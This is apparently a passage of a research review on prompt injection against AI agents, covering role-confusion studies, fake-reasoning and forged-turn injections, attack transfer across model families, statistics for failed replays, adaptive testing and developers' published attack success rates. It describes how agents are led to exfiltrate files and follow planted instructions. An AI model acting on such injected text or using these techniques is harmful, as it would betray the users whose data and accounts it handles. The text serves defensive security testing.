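The work on role confusion is closer to prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated how models represent the source of a text. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside the markers for five roles, including the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers.

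They then put real user messages inside tool markers, where an injection that imitates a user would appear. On four open-weight models, the classifier still gave the messages a 76 to 88% probability of coming from the user, and at most 20% of coming from a tool. The style of the messages therefore affected how the models represented the messages' source more than the markers did.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks on an agent succeeded. Ye and colleagues planted the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that the agent had to summarise. They surrounded the command with text from 212 templates, some of which stated that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's representation was least user-like and 70% when it was most user-like. The command never changed, so differences in its difficulty can't explain the result.

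In a second experiment, a language model wrote fabricated reasoning that imitated the target's own reasoning style. Against agents, adding this text to an injection raised the success rate to 56–70%, compared with mostly 0–2% for ordinary injections. In chat, rewriting the fabricated reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument reduced the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

These results suggest how a technique could transfer widely even when specific texts that use it don't. If many models trust text that resembles their own reasoning, fake reasoning will work on all of them, but a passage that imitates one model's style may not work on another. This fits Dziemian and colleagues' guess that fake reasoning did slightly worse in replays because models use different formats.

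Ye and colleagues didn't report replaying the fabricated reasoning across models in their main experiments, and they tested it only on OpenAI models, which may have similar reasoning styles. The classifier experiments included models from Nvidia and Alibaba, but none larger than about 120 billion parameters. The weakness therefore seems common to several developers' models, but its role in transfer hasn't been tested.

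### Inherited weaknesses

Related models may respond to the same attacks because they share an ancestor. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested this on chat models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat. Classifiers used the original model's internal activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned model not included in their training. They were right at least about 75% of the time. Whether that is better than guessing depends on how many jailbreaks transferred, because if three quarters did, always predicting success would also be right 75% of the time.

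A model is much more similar to its fine-tuned versions than to most other models from the same developer. A developer may change the architecture, training data and safety training between releases, and a small model trained to imitate a competitor's model might behave more like that model than like its own predecessor. Helm and colleagues found that protective prompts optimised on one chat model worked slightly better on models with similar responses than on models from the same provider. Attacks might also transfer better between models with similar responses.

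Injections found with gradients on Qwen3-4B worked on larger Qwen models but almost never on GPT-5. Inheritance within the Qwen family would explain this, but so would a difference in robustness between the models.

### Missing capabilities

An attack can fail because the target isn't capable enough to carry it out. If the garden centre encodes its paragraph, Nadia's assistant has to decode it before it can add the ferns. Some goals also require several correct tool calls. Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer of its users' tasks, so some of its apparent robustness may come from being unable to carry out the attacks.

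*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models outside agents. When a harmful question and a short jailbreak were inserted directly into a model's reasoning, the smallest model in each family was the most robust, and also the most likely to continue as if nothing had been inserted. Larger models may be better at following whatever appears in their reasoning, including an attack.

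But capability explains little of the difference in vulnerability between models in the second competition. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable (a correlation of −0.31), but this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Missing capabilities should also make attacks that worked on strong models fail on weak ones, but those attacks transferred best.

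When GPT-5 failed to comply, it was for a different reason. Hofer and colleagues report that it often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to. It could presumably have made the tool call, but asking first stopped the attack.

Giving a model an attacker's goal as an ordinary user request can show whether the goal is too hard for it. Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen3.6-35B each goal this way up to 50 times and used the share of goals it completed at least once as a rough ceiling on attack success. This control doesn't test whether the model can understand an obscure injection, so encoded text would need a separate check.

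### Separating the explanations

Gray Swan could start by fitting a Rasch model to data it already has. Its replay of the second competition ran each attack once on up to 15 models, which produced the kind of table the Rasch model is designed for. The fit should leave out each attack's result on its source model, because the attack was chosen for succeeding there. If related models still share more successes than attack strength and model robustness predict, that would be evidence for inheritance. If forged messages do better than predicted on some models and worse on others, a single robustness score per model is not enough.

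A new experiment could control factors that the competition did not. It might use six open-weight models, two from each of three families, chosen so that each model has a similarly robust match in another family. The researchers would collect 50 successful attacks against each model, using the same scenarios, method and budget, then run all 300 attacks ten times on every model. That takes 18,000 agent runs, less than half the number in the competition's replay.

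Researchers testing these explanations would first remove cases where the target can't complete the attacker's goal even as an ordinary request. They would then compare related models with unrelated models of equal robustness to test whether the weakness is inherited. To test for a shared weakness, they would rewrite each attack so that it no longer sounds like the user or the model's reasoning, but keep its goal and argument. If role confusion is the common cause, attack success should fall in all three families, and fall most where the rewrite makes the model's internal representation of the text less like that of a trusted source.

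## What can borrowed attacks tell a tester about a closed or unreleased agent?

Replaying borrowed attacks is an easy way to look for weaknesses in an agent that outsiders can't inspect. If an attack works, it proves that the agent has a weakness. If the whole collection fails, the tester learns only that attacks like those rarely work on the agent, not what an attacker could achieve by revising them. Developers also train their models on known attacks, so a collection that worked on last year's models may fail on this year's even if the new models are not much safer.

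### What a failed replay rules out

Suppose Nadia's provider is about to release a new version of her assistant. The provider lets Omar, an outside tester, send text to the agent and watch its tool calls, but he can't see the model's weights, its reasoning or the provider's filters. Omar replays 300 stored injections, once each, and none works.

If 1% of such attacks worked, 300 independent ones would all fail only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Omar can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For *n* attacks that all fail, the limit is

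upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 1% limit applies only to the population that the 300 attacks came from, such as successful attacks that competition participants wrote against models from 2025. Even within that population, a 1% success rate would give someone with another 300 such attacks a 95% chance of at least one success.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 of them provide much less information. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a formula:

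effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*m* is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for ρ.

| What the 300 failed attacks were | Effective number | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated attacks | 300 | 1% |
| 30 templates with 10 variants each | 55 | 5% |
| 10 templates with 30 variants each | 19 | 14% |
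| One template with 300 variants | 2 | 78% |

Running a single attack 300 times has the same drawback. It measures that attack precisely but provides almost no information about others.

In the second public competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. A tester who had only the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL would have found almost nothing on Opus 4.5, and might have put the success rate at 1 or 2% at most. That limit would have been correct for the Qwen3 VL attacks but misleading about the attacks that break Opus 4.5, which come from a different population.

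Failed replays, however many, do not set an upper limit on how well adaptive attacks can work. Replaying stored attacks estimates how well they work on average, while attackers who can revise their attempts are looking for the most effective attack they can find.

A success is easier to interpret than a failure, as long as it is real. Omar should check what the agent did, because a language model acting as judge can mark a failed attack as a success. He should also rerun the attack to see how often it works. One success in 50 runs still proves a weakness, but a less urgent one than 40 in 50.

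Attacks can also fail because the test is faulty. Before trusting a success rate of zero, Omar can replay some of them in the same scaffold with a model known to be vulnerable. If they fail there too, the scaffold may be cutting off the injected text, or the attacks may refer to tools that the agent doesn't have.

### How stored attacks age

Wallace and colleagues report that attacks using fake reasoning, found by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

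Training on such attacks is the obvious explanation. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, so later models have seen many attacks from the same source. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without these attacks, so there is no way to tell how much other changes over those generations may have helped.

Attacks from another source offer a partial check. Anthropic ran Gray Swan's newer benchmark on two consecutive OpenAI models, and Schneier on Security quotes the results. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, in 20.8% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacker, could break GPT-5.5, but only 0.05% of its direct injections succeed on Sol. Sol's resistance to GPT-Red therefore seems to have carried over poorly to Gray Swan's attacks.

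This comparison is imperfect because the 0.05% is a rate per attempt for direct injections, while Gray Swan's benchmark tests indirect injections with up to 15 attempts. OpenAI also says that Sol scores above 97% on several of its own indirect-injection benchmarks. Sol resisted the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* fairly well, even though the paper came out after Sol's release, so OpenAI can't have trained Sol on it.

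When a stored attack stops working, the new model may have learned to reject that wording, that technique, or instructions in tool results generally. Omar can tell these apart with new attacks:

- If the stored fake-reasoning texts fail but freshly written ones work, the model has probably learned the wording.
- If all fake reasoning fails but forged conversation turns work, it has learned the technique.
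- If several unrelated techniques fail as well, the improvement is more likely to be general.

Narrow training can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which He and colleagues (2026) added attacks written by a trained attacker to a model's training data. The attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar problem. After they were trained to recognise injections in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat.

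More varied training seems to generalise better. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a jailbreak study in which robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training data covered more techniques, although the amount of data stayed the same. Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a broad variety of attacks for this reason. Robustness can therefore extend to unseen techniques, but known attacks succeeding less often doesn't show that it has.

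Testing makes attacks stop working sooner. OpenAI keeps training the browser agent in Atlas against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that currently work, and it also uses techniques seen in real attacks. Google catalogues new kinds of attack on its Workspace products through internal and external programmes. If Omar reports a successful injection, the provider may train the next version on it. If the same text then failed on that version, Omar would learn only that the provider had fixed that particular problem.

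### The case for adaptive testing

The best-known argument against relying on stored attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded more than 90% of the time once the attacker could adapt.

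Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against defences as different as Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. In an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues (2025), adaptive attackers with access to the models' internals succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight agent defences they tried.

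Adapting an attack doesn't always help this much. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI could make up to 529 attempts per case and revise the ones that failed, yet it succeeded in only two more cases than AgentDojo's fixed template. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a frontier model trained against injections is a harder target than the defences in the research literature. They note that the two studies used different attackers and budgets, so Haiku 5.5 might do much worse against a better attacker.

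Adaptive attackers also miss vulnerabilities. In Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis quote from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, the general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and an attacker limited to forging conversation turns broke 64%. Forged turns therefore succeeded where the general attacker failed in at least 24% of the scenarios, and a tester who ran only the general attacker would have missed those vulnerabilities.

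Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. If R(c) is the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attack of class *c*, then

lowest R(c) among the classes tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes

An adaptive test will overstate an agent's robustness if it leaves out the agent's weakest class, however many attempts the attacker gets.

Stored attacks sometimes find weaknesses that adaptive ones miss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of Haiku 5.5. Against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments, the model was about as resistant as Anthropic's frontier models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. Perhaps the people who wrote Gray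 Swan's attacks found tricks that the adaptive attacker didn't, or the benchmark's scenarios may be harder. A tester who relied on adaptive attacks alone would have ranked Haiku 5.5 too favourably.

### What developers publish about their own tests

Developers' published results differ in the kind of attack, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. The table shows some examples from 2026.

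| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, with extended thinking | 1 | 31.5% (0.5% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
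| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tool use, general adaptive attacker | 150 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections from GPT-Red | 1 | 0.05% |

VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The model resisted 200 attempts in one environment, but attacks succeeded in more than three quarters of cases in another, so a single success rate for "Opus 4.6" would be almost meaningless. The number of attempts matters nearly as much, since a buyer who saw only the 17.8% figure would judge the model very differently from one who saw the 78.6%.

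Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model. According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 card, safeguards reduced the attack success rate in browser use from 31.5% to 0.5%. With the safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another test with no successful attacks, this time on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in one configuration, so this may be less of an advance than the headline suggests. If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of similar ones, the formula above gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios in which the attacks Anthropic used would succeed. That is a good result, but the limit doesn't cover other attackers or new kinds of website.

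Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so the injection tests evidently don't cover everything. Damianakis and Psounis quote the card's warning that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

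OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives outsiders less information. According to VentureBeat, it covers only known attacks against connectors, which link the model to a user's other services. OpenAI published more results in July with GPT-Red, but they came from an attacker that OpenAI had also used to train the model.

Some comparisons between developers come from a competitor. Anthropic ran the Gray Swan tests in which Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's models did worse than Claude, and it had helped develop the benchmark. The results may well be right, but a test by a government institute would be more convincing.

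### A test sequence for a closed agent

Omar can't rely on any one method, but he can start with the cheapest and use what he learns in the more expensive ones.

| Step | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay attacks from the most robust source models | Attackers can hijack the agent without any practice on it | Attacks from other sources |
| Spread the replays over many techniques | Which techniques the provider needs to fix | Better-written attacks that use the same techniques |
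| Run a trained attacker without feedback | New text fitted to the task works | What the same attacker could do with feedback |
| Let the attacker adapt to the agent | How fast the success rate grows with more attempts | What a better attacker or a larger budget would find |
| Retest on the final scaffold | The attack gets past the finished product | Attacks adapted to the new filters, and later updates |

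Omar would try attacks from robust models first because they are the most likely to work. In the second competition, the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. If Omar had those attacks and all of them failed, the upper limit on their success rate against his agent would be 6.6%. Treating the 13 scenarios behind the attacks as the independent units would raise that limit to 21%. Both limits are far below 44%, so he could conclude that the agent resists these attacks much better than the other models from 2025 did.

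That conclusion would be weaker if the developer had trained the model on the attacks, as Anthropic may have done with those that broke Claude models. Omar should ask the provider which attack collections the model was trained on. If he can't find out, he should give more weight to attacks written after training ended.

Competition attacks are also written for particular scenarios. An injection written for a shopping agent makes little sense in Nadia's inbox, so to reuse its exact text, Omar would need enough access to give the model the original conversation and tools. If the provider lets him use only the finished assistant, he can borrow templates and techniques but few exact texts.

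Spreading the replays over techniques keeps Omar from testing the same trick hundreds of times, but 300 attacks are too few to establish much about each technique. Divided among the 34 techniques in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, they come to about nine per technique. If all nine fail, the upper limit on that technique's success rate is 28%, even though the limit for the whole mixture is 1%. To lower the limit to 5% for every technique, Omar would need 59 independent attacks per technique, or about 2,000 in total.

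A trained attacker avoids the problem of unsuitable texts because it can write new ones for Nadia's actual requests. Reusing one is also fairly quick. Damianakis and Psounis ran the released attacker from *Climbing the Hill* 100 times on each of 97 cases against Haiku 5.5, which took about two hours. They estimate that training such an attacker from scratch would take at least 78 hours on one graphics processor. A failure at this stage shows only that one attacker, with its particular patterns of attack, did not succeed, so a tester would probably learn more from running a second attacker with different training than from doubling the first one's attempts.

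Letting the attacker learn from the agent's responses is the most informative step, because a borrowed attacker can make an agent look more robust than it is, as happened with Muse-Spark-1.3. Omar should report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, so readers can see whether it is still rising.

Adaptive testing has no natural stopping point. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition on every model, even the most robust. If people had been running out of ideas, the rate would have fallen. An adaptive test that ends without a success therefore shows only that one attacker failed within a stated budget, and Omar should describe it that way.

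An outside tester has less information than a developer whose attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, as OpenAI's can. With equal skill and budget, the developer's failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than the outside tester's. But the outside tester has no product to sell, and so has less reason to overstate the agent's robustness. The best arrangement would be to give outside testers the same reasoning traces under a confidentiality agreement.

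The final scaffold needs its own test because filters, confirmation steps or renamed tools can stop an attack that worked on the model. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful AutoPI injections for 351 AgentDojo scenarios, unchanged, against the same model with three defences added one at a time.

| Added defence | Injections that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Progent | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% |

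These defences lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. They may also be weaker than they look, because AutoPI hadn't adapted to them, and Damianakis and Psounis describe the rates as a lower bound. Omar would also get only a lower bound if he found attacks on the bare model, replayed them on the finished assistant and stopped there. He needs to save part of his budget for adapting the attacks to the product Nadia will use. Since attacks developed in a simulation may fail on the live agent, he should adapt them on the live agent, using a test account and no real money.

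The results still won't show how often attackers will succeed against Nadia, because Omar knows her requests, can fail hundreds of times and runs no risk of being caught. A garden centre has none of these advantages, although it can mail thousands of people at once. A test like this is most useful for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of the same agent.

### Who should hold the attacks?

The first step of the sequence depends on attacks that Omar probably can't get. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena published only the 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that didn't work on any closed model. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Anyone can download the software for running the scenarios, but it doesn't include the attack texts. Anyone can also ask the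 organisers to run the full benchmark.

This caution is reasonable because the attacks most useful to testers are also the most dangerous. They work on many models, including some that were not in the contest. Publishing them would help attackers immediately, whereas a developer may need months to train a more resistant model. It would also let every developer train on the benchmark, which would then be of little use as a test.

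Keeping some attacks private limits what independent researchers can test. The organisers selected the 95 public attacks because these had failed on closed models, so if Omar replays them on a closed agent and they fail again, he learns almost nothing. He can still use them to test open-weight models and to check the organisers' claims about these 95. But he can't check the more important finding, that attacks from robust models transfer best, because all the attacks from Opus 4.5 are private.

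Asking the organisers for an evaluation solves part of this problem. A researcher would get success rates for a new model, but probably couldn't find out whether the successes came from a few near-identical texts or whether the judge had scored them correctly. The researcher would also depend on Gray Swan, a company that works with the developers whose models it tests.

The government institutes are in a better position because they have the complete set of attacks and could test an unreleased model with the ones its developer didn't receive. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its security measurements. Outsiders would benefit only if the institutes published the results, along with the number of attempts and the kinds of attack they used.

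Gray Swan could also publish a table of the attacks without releasing any dangerous text. Each row could give one attack's scenario, source model, technique, a code for its author, and its result on each of the 15 targets. Anyone could then compare source models within the same scenarios, correct for repeated templates, and test whether related models share weaknesses. Gray Swan would need to be careful with the author codes, since participants' public scores might reveal who wrote which attacks.

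Keeping everything secret also becomes harder to justify as automated attackers improve. Damianakis and Psounis released AutoPI's code and the attacks it generated, and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker is public too. But these tools succeeded in very few cases against Haiku 5.5, so the best human-written attacks may still be worth protecting. The organisers could release each attack once it no longer works on any widely used model, and rerun the collection every few months to check.
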